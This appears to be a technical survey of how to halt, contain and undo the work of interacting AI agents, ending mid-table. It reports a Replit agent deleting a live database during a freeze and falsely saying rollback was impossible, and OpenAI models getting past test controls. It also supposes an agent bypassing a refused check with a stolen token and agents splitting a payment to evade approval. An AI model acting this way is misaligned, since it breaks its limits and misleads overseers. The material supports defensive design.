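# Stopping and undoing the work of interacting AI agents: runtime policy enforcement, automatic halts, rollback and the containment of spreading failures

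## What AI agents do when they work together, and what it means to stop them

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions to complete a task. A model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, acts on some of that text by running programs, querying databases, sending emails or moving money. Companies now put several agents on one job, with one agent planning and others doing parts of the work. An error in one agent can spread to the others and affect the outside world before any person notices. Someone then has to stop the work, find out what the stop achieved, and fix what went wrong in the meantime.

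### The loop, and how agents share work

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness assembles a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a *tool call*, which is a request to run a program, look something up or use some other service. The harness carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. That message is only the model's account of what it did, and Bolin points out that the agent's output also includes any changes the tool calls made to files.

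The model reaches the outside world only through the harness. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on how agents behave under different harnesses, places the harness between the model and everything else. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the model proposes the next step and the harness determines what the model sees and what it can do. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) goes further and includes control mechanisms in the definition, such as limits and checks that act while the task runs. Anyone who wants to stop an agent has to distinguish the model from the harness, because a prompt that forbids an action works only if the model complies, while a control in the harness works whatever the model writes, as long as the agent has no other way to act.

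Delegation uses the same loop. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent receives a question, saves a plan to memory and starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each subagent has its own loop and its own context window (the text the model can take into account at one time), and each returns its findings to the lead agent. The model calls a subagent as it would any other tool. For example, the harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) offers commands to spawn, list, wait for and terminate subagents alongside commands to read and write files. A subagent may also delegate, which produces what *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls a delegation chain. Agents can also affect one another without delegation, by exchanging messages or by writing to a file or memory store that another agent reads later.

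### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a manufacturer owes a supplier £18,000 and gives a *planner agent* the job of paying it. The planner tells a *research agent*, which reads the web, to find the supplier's current bank details, and a *payment agent*, which can submit transfers through a payment tool, to agree the amount and pay it. All three agents share a notes file. The payment agent also exchanges messages with the *supplier's agent*, which another company owns and runs on its own machines. The research agent finds a page, either outdated or forged, that gives the wrong account number.

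| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The research agent writes the wrong account number into the notes file. |
| 10:04 | The payment agent reads the number and calls the payment tool, which puts the transfer in its outgoing queue. |
| 10:10 | The payment tool hands the queue to the bank. |
| 10:12 | The payment agent informs the supplier's agent that the money is on its way, and the supplier's agent releases the goods. |

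An *external effect* is a change outside the agent's own memory, such as a payment made or a file deleted. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) counts an effect as having happened at its *commit point*, the moment after which the tool that performs the effect can no longer withdraw it by itself. For an e-mail, this is the handover for delivery; for a card payment, it is the request that captures the money. Preparing an action or submitting it to a check that may still refuse it does not count as performing it.

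In the example, the commit point is 10:10. Until then, the payment tool can delete the entry from its own queue. Afterwards, the money comes back only if the bank or the holder of the other account cooperates. The definition includes the words "by itself" because an effect may still be repairable after its commit point. A company with a backup can restore a deleted file, for example. Other effects can't be repaired at all. In *Remediation*, a blog post on what happens after agents go wrong, Vanlightly gives the example of an e-mail, which nobody can unread.

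Suppose an operator kills the payment agent's process at 10:07. The program ends and the model receives no further prompts. But the transfer is queued in the payment tool, a separate program that is still running, and the bank receives it on schedule at 10:10. An opinion article in Gulf News uses its own hypothetical payment to argue that a business that has stopped its agent must still check whether the instruction is pending, has completed or can still be stopped. The article also reports advice that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in August 2026. The centre wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug", a phrase quoted in CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. According to Gulf News, that may mean cutting network access and the links between agents and the machines that run their models, because ending the agents' processes may not be enough.

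### Block, pause, halt, contain, undo

A manager who wants the agents "stopped" may have any of five interventions in mind, and they leave the £18,000 in different places.

The earliest opportunity to stop the transfer comes at 10:04. A *gate* is a check outside the model that can allow, block or rewrite a proposed action before it commits. This gate compares the account number with the one on last year's invoices and *blocks* the tool call, so no transfer enters the queue and the supplier remains unpaid. Everything else keeps running, and the wrong number is still in the notes file. The payment agent receives the refusal as the result of its call, continues its loop and may try to make the payment another way.

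The harness could instead *pause* the work and ask a person, leaving the payment pending until they answer. Khan describes what operators expect of such controls: no guarded effect goes out between the pause and the decision, a rejected effect never happens, each effect happens at most once after a resumption, and no further effect lands after a cancellation or a timeout. Khan derives these expectations from the controls' names and documentation; the makers of agent software have not promised them as a formal specification. Even a pause that meets all of them does not protect against a mistaken approval. If a tired clerk clicks "approve", the transfer joins the queue and the money goes to the wrong account. Government guidance nonetheless relies on human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written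 jointly with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends prior human approval for high-impact actions, and adds that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when the system must ask for it.

A *halt* is an intervention after which no further external effect of the stopped work should occur. This requires more than ending the process. A halt ordered at 10:07 must also reach the payment tool's queue to prevent the payment. A halt ordered at 10:11 is too late to prevent the payment, but it still prevents the 10:12 message to the supplier's agent. A halt does not undo earlier effects. Even within one harness, a designer has to decide what stopping does to running tools, open approval requests, helpers and later requests, among other things, according to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026).

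Suppose that nobody notices the error until 10:20, when the money is already in the wrong account. *Containment* means keeping a fault from reaching anything it has not yet reached, so it does not bring the money back. The manufacturer locks the notes file so that tomorrow's invoice is not paid into the same account, and warns the supplier before the supplier's accounts department marks the debt as paid. Containment can leave much of the system running, since the planner may have other jobs that never involved the wrong account number. The manufacturer could also halt all three agents and contain very little, because they would use the wrong number again if somebody restarted them in the morning without changing the notes file.

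The last step is *undoing*, which works differently for the file and the money. The manufacturer can restore the notes file to the version saved before 10:00, which is a *rollback*. It has no saved version of the bank's books, so it can only ask for the money back. A returned transfer is a *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one. If the request succeeds, the statement shows two transfers and the supplier is still waiting for payment. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, an executive at Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for agents' changes, concedes that bank transfers and other actions outside a company are harder to undo. The order of the steps also matters, because if the manufacturer restores the file while the research agent is still running with the wrong number in its context window, the agent can write the number back.

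In a real case from July 2025, a single coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database despite a freeze on all changes. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, had declared the freeze while building an application with the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes posts in which Lemkin complained that the product gave him no way to enforce a freeze. The agent also told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried it and it worked. A Replit spokesperson confirmed to IT Brew that the data came back from checkpoints (saved copies of a system's state) and that the agent had "hallucinated" its answer.

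### What several agents add

In the Replit case, the same agent made the error and did the damage, whereas in the invoice example different agents did each. The research agent, which can't move money, made the error. The payment agent then moved the money, correctly following its notes. An inspector who looked only at the payment agent would find an authorised payer settling a real invoice for the right amount. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe the same difficulty in a scenario where planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve payments. Investigators struggle to establish which component caused a bad outcome because each agent works within a limited scope and the logs are fragmented. In another of the agencies' scenarios, agents accept one another's invented outputs as true. The notes file in the invoice example makes that easy because it holds an account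 number but, unless someone designed it to record more, doesn't show that the number came from a single dubious web page.

There are also more processes to stop, because every agent runs its own loop. Ending the planner at 10:03 leaves the payment agent with its assignment and its access to the payment tool. Operators may not know in advance how many loops there will be. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, and the cyber agencies warn that agents may spawn sub-agents in ways that operators cannot always see. Stopping the subagents through the lead agent can also be difficult. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked. Anthropic expected that letting all the agents run at once would remove this bottleneck but make it harder to manage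 how errors spread from one agent to another.

Agents could act faster than the example suggests. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* assumes that an agent's action takes between about 100 milliseconds and several seconds. At that pace, the chain from the notes file to the bank could finish in well under a minute, and an operator who notices at 10:07 would be reading about actions already taken. Stopping the agents therefore depends largely on software that acts before a person does, or on a deliberate delay such as the payment tool's queue, which gives the manufacturer six extra minutes in the example.

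Some of the agents belong to other organisations, and the effects of an agent's actions can spread from one organisation to another. In July 2026, according to Gulf News, OpenAI's models got past the controls on a cyber security test and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. The manufacturer cannot stop the supplier's agent directly, but it can send a message saying that the payment went astray and the goods should stay in the warehouse. That message enters the supplier's agent's loop as one more piece of text, and the model may act on it, ignore it or flag it as attempted fraud.

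## Finding and instrumenting the points where agents connect

The wrong account number reached the bank through a notes file, which the manufacturer regarded as storage. Nobody puts a check on a connection they don't know about, so the first step is to find the connections. An *integration point* is any place where one agent's output, authority or stored data can reach another agent or an outside system. A password that would let the research agent into the payment tool is an integration point even if the agent has never used it. A scratch file that only the planner can open doesn't count. Reading the same web page doesn't connect two agents unless one of them can edit the page, as with a company wiki.

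Integration points come in seven main kinds, and a control placed at each has a different view of what is going on.

| Kind | Visible to a control there | What the control can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The tool's name, its arguments and its result | A call before it runs, or a result before the model reads it | Where an argument came from; jobs that the tool leaves running |
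| Message between agents | Sender, recipient and text | Delivery | Whether a plausible statement is true; anything that travels another way |
| Delegation of a task | The assignment, the parent agent and the permissions that go with the task | The start of a subagent, or some of its permissions | What the subagent later reads elsewhere |
| Shared storage and memory | Each write and read, and which agent made it | A write, or a read of a suspect entry | Copies already in an agent's context window |
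| Shared credentials | Each use of the credential at the service that accepts it | All further use, once somebody revokes it | Which of several holders acted |
| Network access | Destination and volume, plus content if the control can decrypt it | All traffic to a destination | Harm through permitted destinations |
| Link to the servers that run the model | Every prompt and every reply | The next step of every agent on that link | Queued jobs and programs that need no further model output |

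One event often appears at several points. The 10:04 transfer is a tool call, a use of a credential and a network connection, so there are three chances to stop it. The link to the model's servers shows the most because the harness sends the whole prompt at every step, so the wrong account number appears there as soon as the payment agent has read the notes file. It is also the least selective place to intervene, since cutting it at 10:07 would stall all three agents without removing the transfer from the queue.

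Agents that share credentials are hard to trace or stop separately later. If the planner and the payment agent log in to the payment tool with the same token, the tool's records show a single user, and revoking the token locks out both. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note a related gap in OAuth tokens, the usual access passes for online services, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Each token belongs to one service and can't link the activity of subagents to the agent that created them.

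### Working backwards from the payment

A design diagram records what people meant to connect. A search that starts from the outside effects and works backwards tends to find more:

1. List the outside effects that matter.
2. For each effect, find every credential and network route that would permit it, and everyone who holds one.
3. For each holder, list everything it reads before it acts. Then ask the same about whoever writes those inputs, until the trail ends at a person or a source outside the company.
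4. Compare the resulting map with the declared connections and with the logs.
5. Treat anything that two agents can both write to as a channel between them, whatever its owner calls it.

In the invoice example, the first effect on the list is a transfer leaving the manufacturer's account. The bank accepts transfer requests from the payment tool, which accepts them from the payment agent. Before acting, the payment agent reads the planner's assignment, messages from the supplier's agent, replies from the payment tool and the notes file. The diagram shows all of these inputs except the notes file. All three of the manufacturer's agents can write to that file, and one of them, the research agent, reads the open web. So anyone who can publish a web page has a path to the manufacturer's bank account, even though the diagram has no line between the research agent and the payment agent.

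The logs confirm the path, showing that the research agent wrote to the file at 10:00 and the payment agent read it at 10:04. A day earlier, the logs would not have shown this path because nobody had used the file for an invoice yet, but the file's permissions already listed three writers. If a connection appears on the diagram but never in the logs, either nobody uses it and the manufacturer can remove it, or agents use it and their use isn't logged.

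The fifth step deliberately covers many shared resources, including calendars, ticket queues, databases and even the names of files in a common folder. An error can spread wherever one agent writes and another reads, and two agents that can both write can exchange messages. Instead of banning the notes file, the manufacturer can make it record the author and source of each entry and reject bank details that rest on a single web page. These records can also be used to build a provenance graph, which links each agent's output to what the agent had read.

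### Routes around the gate

Finding the routes matters because a gate protects only the ones that pass through it. Saltzer and Schroeder included *complete mediation* in their 1975 principles of secure design. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* restates the classical form of the principle, which requires a system to check every access to every object. For agents, this means that every action of a given kind must pass through the gate, with no other route. Improving the gate's rules does not help meet this condition.

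Suppose the manufacturer puts its account-number check into the payment agent's own harness, as a function that runs before the transfer tool. The same agent can also run shell commands, and its token for the payment tool is in a configuration file on the same machine. After the check refuses a transfer, the model could read the token and call the payment tool's web address directly. This needn't be malicious, since agents often respond to an error by trying another way. The transfer would then go through even though the check had correctly refused it.

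The manufacturer can close this route by moving the token to a separate gateway, on a machine where the payment agent can't run commands. The agent sends its request to the gateway, which checks the account number, adds the token and forwards the request. A direct call now fails because it has no token. Alternatively, a firewall can let only the gateway reach the payment tool, so a leaked token is useless from anywhere else. For payments it makes sense to do both, because each still protects the payment tool if the other fails. The guarantee still covers only the routes that the search found. Routing every request through the gateway also doesn't ensure that its check is adequate. If it compares only the amount with the invoice, it will let the £18,000 payment through.

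A prohibition in the prompt is weaker than either version because it depends on the model's compliance. Microsoft points out that such an instruction sits in the same stream of text as user input, retrieved documents and material that an attacker may control. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) instead require the host application to authorise each tool call before it runs. They claim no formal guarantee of safety. Part of the difficulty, which they list as a threat, is that a new plugin, tool server or subagent can give an agent more ways to act than its user expected. Each addition may open another route, so the search for routes has to be repeated whenever somebody extends the system.

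### Two designs for runtime control

A gate needs a moment at which to act and some facts to act on. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS), an open specification still in beta in its published example, standardises both. Microsoft defines eight interception points in an agent's run: startup, user input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output, and shutdown. A check then runs as follows:

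1. The harness hands over a *snapshot* of what it knows about the run, such as the user's role, earlier tool calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data involved.
2. ACS puts the snapshot into a standard format and adds evidence from any classifiers or outside services that the company has connected.
3. A policy engine applies the company's rules to the result.
4. ACS returns one of four verdicts (allow, warn, deny or escalate), and the harness carries it out. If the processing fails, the action does not go ahead.

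In Microsoft's worked example, a rule that runs before each tool call reads the recipient's address and stops an e-mail agent from writing to outsiders. For the payment agent, the same interception point would supply the account number and the amount. But ACS evaluates each check separately, so a rule about where the account number came from works only if the harness has put that history into the snapshot. The research agent's write to the notes file and the payment agent's read from it each pass a check in separate runs, and none of the eight interception points is specific to shared storage or delegation, so somebody has to write the code that connects the two. ACS also depends on the harness to supply the facts and apply the verdict, so a shell command that calls the payment tool directly is subject only to whatever rule covers shell commands.

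The five-plane architecture moves more of the enforcement outside the agent. A reasoning plane makes one decision about each proposed action, based on the agent's plan, the history of the session and the chain of people and agents who delegated the task. Four other planes, which correspond to security systems companies already run, enforce the decision. The identity plane issues a short-lived credential with reduced permissions, the network plane controls which services the agent can reach, the endpoint plane checks the machine, and the data plane limits which records the agent can retrieve. The policy can require some of these planes to confirm before the action proceeds, and if one of them can't comply, the action does not go ahead.

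The architecture calculates an agent's authority as the intersection of the unexpired permissions along its delegation chain:

*effective authority = permissions of the finance manager ∩ planner ∩ payment agent*

If the manager may read invoices, pay suppliers and send mail, the planner may read invoices and pay suppliers, and the payment agent may only pay suppliers, the intersection of their permissions is "pay suppliers". If the research agent, which lacks that permission, had delegated the payment, the intersection would not have included it and the reasoning plane would have refused. This is a good defence against an agent that uses another agent's authority. It does not prevent the invoice error, because the research agent wrote a number in a file rather than delegating the payment, and everyone in the delegation chain had permission to pay.

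The reasoning plane can intervene at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves content, selects a tool, fills in the arguments, commits the action, receives the result and seals the record. According to the paper, every harness exposes the commit but few expose the plan, and a system with access only to the commit covers one of the seven points. The evidence for the design is also narrow, since its single author tested the decision-making core with simulated agents and planes. The core computed the correct intersection for all 5,000 randomly generated delegation chains, which supports the arithmetic but doesn't show how the design would perform in a company.

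The architecture links its records in a chain so that a deletion leaves a visible break. In 2,000 trials, each with one record deleted at random, the chain alone revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed those at the end of the chain, where no later record refers back to the deleted one. Just after an incident, these are the records investigators want most. Adding a periodic signed statement of the latest record raised detection to 100 per cent.

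### Telling agents apart

Both designs assume that a company controls the harness or the systems around it. Chan and colleagues propose infrastructure for a wider setting, where agents from many parties interact.

An *agent ID* identifies one running instance of an agent and may link to certificates or to a responsible person. It lets an investigator connect subagents with the agent that started them, and lets a service block one instance without blocking everybody who uses the same model. IDs only help if the other party recognises them, and attackers can steal them. An *agent channel* separates agents' traffic from people's, for example through a dedicated interface or a reserved block of network addresses. If malicious text starts spreading from agent to agent, the service can close the channel without cutting off human customers. But agents that can use the ordinary website may keep doing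 so. Chan and colleagues suggest attracting agents to the channel with simpler interfaces and higher usage limits.

An *oversight layer* combines a monitor, which detects when an action needs attention, with an interface that lets a person or a trusted program intervene. It is useful even if only one company adopts it, so it is the obvious place for the manufacturer to start. It usually fails because people ignore warnings that come too often or take too long to understand.

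### What the two protocols carry

Much of this depends on what agents' requests contain, which two open protocols increasingly determine. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a harness (the client) to tools, which run on servers. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other.

The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so every request is now self-contained. Its changelog states that clients *should* identify themselves in each request, which in the protocol's terminology is a recommendation. Each application declares its own name and version. This is useful for sorting logs, but two payment agents in the same product would look identical. Proof of authority comes from separate authorisation rules, which the release tightened by, among other things, tying a client's credentials to the server that issued them.

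Requests over the web must now also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can block the transfer tool without opening the body. But the account number is in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers can't block a transfer with the wrong account number without blocking every transfer.

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation should stop work and send no response, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or can't be cancelled. The client gets no confirmation either way. In the invoice example, the payment tool returned "queued" at 10:04, which completed the request, so there was nothing left to cancel at 10:07. The tool would need a separate command for deleting queue entries.

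The Model Context Protocol has an optional extension for long-running work, in which the server returns a handle that the client can later use to cancel the task. The extension dropped the command for listing tasks because listing them isn't safe without sessions, according to the protocol's release-candidate announcement (2026). An operator who has lost the handle therefore can't recover it by listing tasks.

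The release deprecated MCP's own logging feature in favour of standard error output and OpenTelemetry, a common system for collecting software records. The old feature will keep working for at least a year. The release also standardised the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, so one trace can follow a tool call through the server and whatever the server calls next. A trace of the invoice job could contain both the write to the notes file and the later read, but it wouldn't show that the read depended on the write unless somebody also recorded that link.

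A2A identifies each agent through an Agent Card. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this file lists the agent's identity, abilities and network address, and how callers must prove their own identity. The card doesn't establish whether the agent can be trusted. Lin (2026) writes in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's blog post, that operators must still validate credentials and restrict which remote agents are reachable.

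A2A has a command for cancelling tasks, but Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says only that, if the agent supports cancellation, the caller should expect no more updates about the task. The task's effects could continue after the updates stop. For record-keeping, each task has an identifier, a state and a history. According to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, an unofficial summary, version 1.0 clarifies that callers see tasks only within the scope of their own authenticated identity. This protects other customers' privacy but also limits what an investigator at one company can look up.

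### Delay, privacy and upkeep

Policy decisions take almost no time. In the test of the five-plane architecture, the core needed about 5 to 15 microseconds on average to apply a policy with 32 clauses. Enforcement is slower. According to the paper, issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds, a live check of the machine takes up to hundreds, and a detailed classification of data can potentially take seconds. A job with 300 tool calls that waits 50 milliseconds for a credential each time takes 15 seconds longer, a delay few companies would mind when paying invoices. Classifying every record an agent touches could slow the job severely. The architecture allows some slow checks to finish after the action, which is far more suitable for an edit to a draft than for an £18,000 transfer.

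Inspecting more of an agent's traffic can catch more errors, but it also exposes more private information. A gateway that checks only tool names collects little personal data, but it can't catch a wrong account number. A control on the link to the model's servers can, but it handles every prompt, including whatever the agents have read in staff e-mails. Any stored copies then need protection too. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity records tied to agent IDs could show attackers which agents are worth targeting and which services they use. As one remedy, they discuss having a trusted intermediary hold the identity of the person behind an agent and reveal it only when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

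Upkeep may take the most work over time. Microsoft reports that its customers had been adding their own checks throughout their code, and that controls built for one agent framework have to be rewritten for the next. A portable specification reduces that work, though each harness still has to supply accurate snapshots. Protocol changes also create work. In July, the new version of MCP dropped the session identifier, so a gateway that used it to group an agent's requests now needs another method. Each new tool or shared folder puts the map of connections further out of date.

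### At the company's boundary

The map ends at the supplier's agent. The manufacturer can log what it sends there and what comes back, but it can't see which tools the agent uses or who else reads its messages. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes this a design principle called "opaque execution", which lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools. Companies have good commercial reasons to want that, but it also means the manufacturer can't achieve complete mediation over the release of the goods, however much it instruments its own side.

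Certificates could fill part of the gap by providing outside assurance about how the other side runs its agents. Chan and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent in TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

Shared records are no further along. The five-plane architecture gives each record identifiers that could be used to match one company's entries with another's, but leaves open how two companies would keep a joint record that neither can alter unnoticed. It also offers a method for working with incomplete records, which is supposed to set an outer limit on what the agents can have done and narrow that limit as more records arrive. The reported test contradicts this, because the reconstruction never shrank when records were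 added across 1,000 simulated workflows, a result the author counts as a success.

The remaining place to intervene is the boundary of the manufacturer's own system. At 10:12, two minutes after the money leaves, the payment agent sends the message that prompts the supplier's agent to release the goods. A gate on outgoing messages could hold it until the bank confirms the name on the receiving account. Once the message has gone, the manufacturer has to rely on whatever controls the supplier has installed.

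## How one agent's error spreads to the others

In the invoice example, the research agent's error reached the payment agent through the notes file. The error then affected the supplier's agent, although the payment agent's message contained no account number. A *cascade* is the spread of one agent's error or unwanted behaviour to others through their connections. A case counts as a cascade if the later agent would have acted differently without the connection.

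### Cascades, common causes and joint plans

Agents can also fail together from a *common cause*, without passing an error to one another. Suppose all three of the manufacturer's agents run on the same model, which misreads the decimal separator on foreign invoices. Each agent gets the amount wrong when it reads the invoice, so cutting the links between the agents would not prevent the errors.

Agents may also jointly carry out a plan that nobody wanted. If payments above £5,000 need approval, the planner might split the £18,000 into four transfers of £4,500, and the payment agent might submit them. Correcting the notes file wouldn't help, because neither agent is working from a wrong fact.

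| What happened | Suitable countermeasure | What would not help |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade: the payment agent uses the research agent's wrong number | Block the number on its way between agents and correct every stored copy | Replacing the payment agent's model |
| Common cause: every agent misreads the same invoice | Add a check that doesn't share the weakness, such as a fixed rule or a different model | Cutting the links between agents |
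| Joint plan: two agents split a payment to avoid approval | Halt both agents, withdraw their permissions and apply the limit to the total | Supplying better information |

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly distinguish cascading failures from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. They also describe a conformity bias, where agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. They say less about joint plans because they focus on unreliable agents rather than deceptive ones.

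Having a second agent review the first is a weaker safeguard when both run on the same model. Suppose two reviewing agents each miss 20 per cent of wrong account numbers. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent of the wrong numbers. If they share a model and miss exactly the same numbers, both will miss 20 per cent, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Real pairs probably fall in between. Using two different models helps when the weakness is in the model, but both may still accept a forged web page. A rule that compares the number with last year's invoice avoids both problems.

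An error in input that several agents share can do far more damage than an error that starts with one agent. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in question-answering tasks, either in the shared input or in a single agent's input. They tested six ways of organising the agents, each with three models from the Qwen family. On average, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a mixture of models would help.

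### A threshold for growth

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a cascade much as epidemiologists model an infection, by following one false claim through a group of agents. An agent has *adopted* the claim if its output states or depends on it. For example, if the claim is a wrong account number, a payment agent that submits a transfer to that account has adopted the claim, even if it never mentions the number in a message. An agent that quotes the number in order to reject it has not adopted the claim.

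The model has four ingredients:

- *sᵢ(t)* is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*.
- *β* (beta) is the transmission probability, the chance that a message from an agent that has adopted the claim makes its reader adopt it in the next round.
- *δ* (delta) is the recovery rate, the chance per round that an agent drops the claim, for instance after checking it.
- *A* is a table of connections, in which the entry *aᵢⱼ* is 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 otherwise.

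From one round to the next, the probability changes as follows:

*sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · fᵢ(t)*

*fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))*

The first term covers agents that had already adopted the claim and kept it. The second covers new adoptions, where *f* is the chance that at least one of the messages an agent reads persuades it. If the payment agent reads a message from each of two agents that have adopted the wrong number, and *β* is 0.2, then *f* is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.36. This calculation assumes that the two messages succeed or fail independently. If they always succeed or fail together, *f* is 0.2.

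While few agents have adopted the claim, the formula implies that adoption grows by a factor of about *(1 − δ) + β · ρ(A)* per round, where *ρ(A)* is the *spectral radius* of the table of connections. The claim spreads if this factor is above 1, that is, if *β · ρ(A)* exceeds *δ*.

The spectral radius measures how quickly the number of possible routes through the network multiplies. If a hub exchanges messages with four workers, an error at the hub can reach all four in one round, and each of them can send it back in the next. The number of routes quadruples every two rounds, so it doubles each round on average and the spectral radius is 2. If all five agents read one another directly, an error can spread from each agent to four others in every round, and the spectral radius is 4.

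Suppose the hub and its workers have a *β* of 0.2 and a *δ* of 0.3. The growth factor is 0.7 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.1, so a small probability of adoption grows about 2.6-fold in ten rounds. If a check between the agents halves *β*, the factor is 0.7 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9, and the probability falls to about a third of its original value in ten rounds. A modest reduction in *β* can therefore be enough to make an error die out instead of spreading, at least in a network where messages keep circulating.

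### Where the threshold fails

Many workflows don't send messages in loops. In a one-way chain, for example, each agent passes its work to the next and gets nothing back. A chain of five agents has no route longer than four steps, so its spectral radius, *ρ(A)*, is zero. *β · ρ(A)* is then also zero and can't exceed *δ*, so by this criterion an error never spreads down a chain, however readily the agents accept errors.

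The experiments contradict this. The appendix to *From Spark to Fire* specifies the chain as four one-way links between five agents, so its spectral radius is 0. Yet the tracer that Xie and colleagues planted had reached 92 per cent of the agents after five rounds. With their estimates for this chain, *β* = 0.92 and *δ* = 0.005, the expected number of agents carrying the tracer rises from 1 to about 1.9 in the first round, while the threshold formula gives a growth factor of 0.995.

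The full model handles the chain well because it follows the error from link to link, but the spectral radius shortcut fails. The spectral radius describes what happens over many rounds, and an error can reach the end of a short chain long before then. The shortcut also fails for a hub that sends instructions but receives no replies, where the spectral radius is 0 yet one bad instruction can mislead every worker. Multiplying the transmission probabilities along the path is more suitable for one-way workflows. With a *β* of 0.92, an error has about a 72 per cent chance of passing all four links at the first attempt.

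The fitted values deserve caution even for networks with loops. The tracer was a meaningless codeword, so the agents had no factual reason to reject it. Xie and colleagues also fitted two free parameters to only four data points for each type of network. On logs of realistic attacks, the model's mean squared error was 0.029, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 17 percentage points between the predicted and observed share of affected agents. In these logs *δ* was never above 0.02, so almost any network with a loop would exceed the threshold. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a theoretical heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor of risk.

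### What happened in six frameworks

The same group also tested six widely used frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about moving a data source and counted how many agents ended up relying on it. By the end, every agent had adopted the notice in five frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), and an average of 89.2 per cent had done so in LangChain. Each team had only three or four agents, and including a reviewer did not reliably stop the spread.

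These figures are close to a worst case, since the notice was part of the first agent's standing instructions, which models generally follow. The starting point also mattered a great deal in the two frameworks built around a hub:

| Framework | Agents affected when the error started at the hub | When it started at a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

In LangGraph, a worker agent's error reaches the other workers only through the supervising agent, so a company using this design should check the supervisor's messages first. It also needs to know which agents can spread errors to all the others in practice. The manufacturer's diagram might show only the planner in that position, but if every agent reads a notes file that the research agent writes to, the research agent's errors can reach them all too.

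Xie and colleagues then planted false claims through ordinary messages, as an outside attacker might. A bare claim rarely affected the final result, although it did in 46.7 per cent of runs in one set of mathematical tasks. When they presented the claim as company policy, it affected 85 to 100 per cent of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where it affected 31.7 to 51.7 per cent. A false security warning worked about as well. So *β* depends on wording as well as on the network. A forged page that describes the new account number as "verified by finance" may be much more dangerous than one that only lists it.

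They also corrected an error at steps 2, 4 and 6 of a workflow, by which time the agents had accumulated 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds of contaminated work. They interpret this increase as growing resistance to correction. But contaminated work rises with delay almost by definition, so the figures measure how much there is to clean up, not whether agents become harder to persuade.

### Checking claims between agents

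To prevent such cascades, Xie and colleagues built a gate that sits between the agents and checks individual claims. It keeps a *lineage graph*, a type of provenance graph that records where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. A message passes through the following steps:

1. The gate holds the message and splits it into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with those it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from them may pass, and claims that contradict them may not. All others count as uncertain.
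3. The setting determines what happens to uncertain claims. *Speed* forwards them with a warning label, *Balanced* verifies those from influential agents, and *Strict* verifies them all. Verification combines retrieved evidence with the judgement of a language model.
4. If any claim fails, the gate returns the message to its sender with the contrary evidence and a request to rewrite it. After a fixed number of attempts, the gate removes claims that still fail and forwards those that are still uncertain with a high-risk label.

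If the manufacturer's gate had confirmed last year's account number, the new one would contradict it and the gate would return the message. A genuine change of bank would also have to wait for confirmation. With a new supplier, the gate would have nothing to compare the number with, so *Speed* would forward it with a warning and the payment agent might pay anyway. The manufacturer would also have to route writes to the notes file through the gate, which otherwise checks only messages.

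The researchers tested the gate on three frameworks against three kinds of planted claim, and compared it with simpler defences:

| Defence | Final result free of the planted error | Final result free of the error and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
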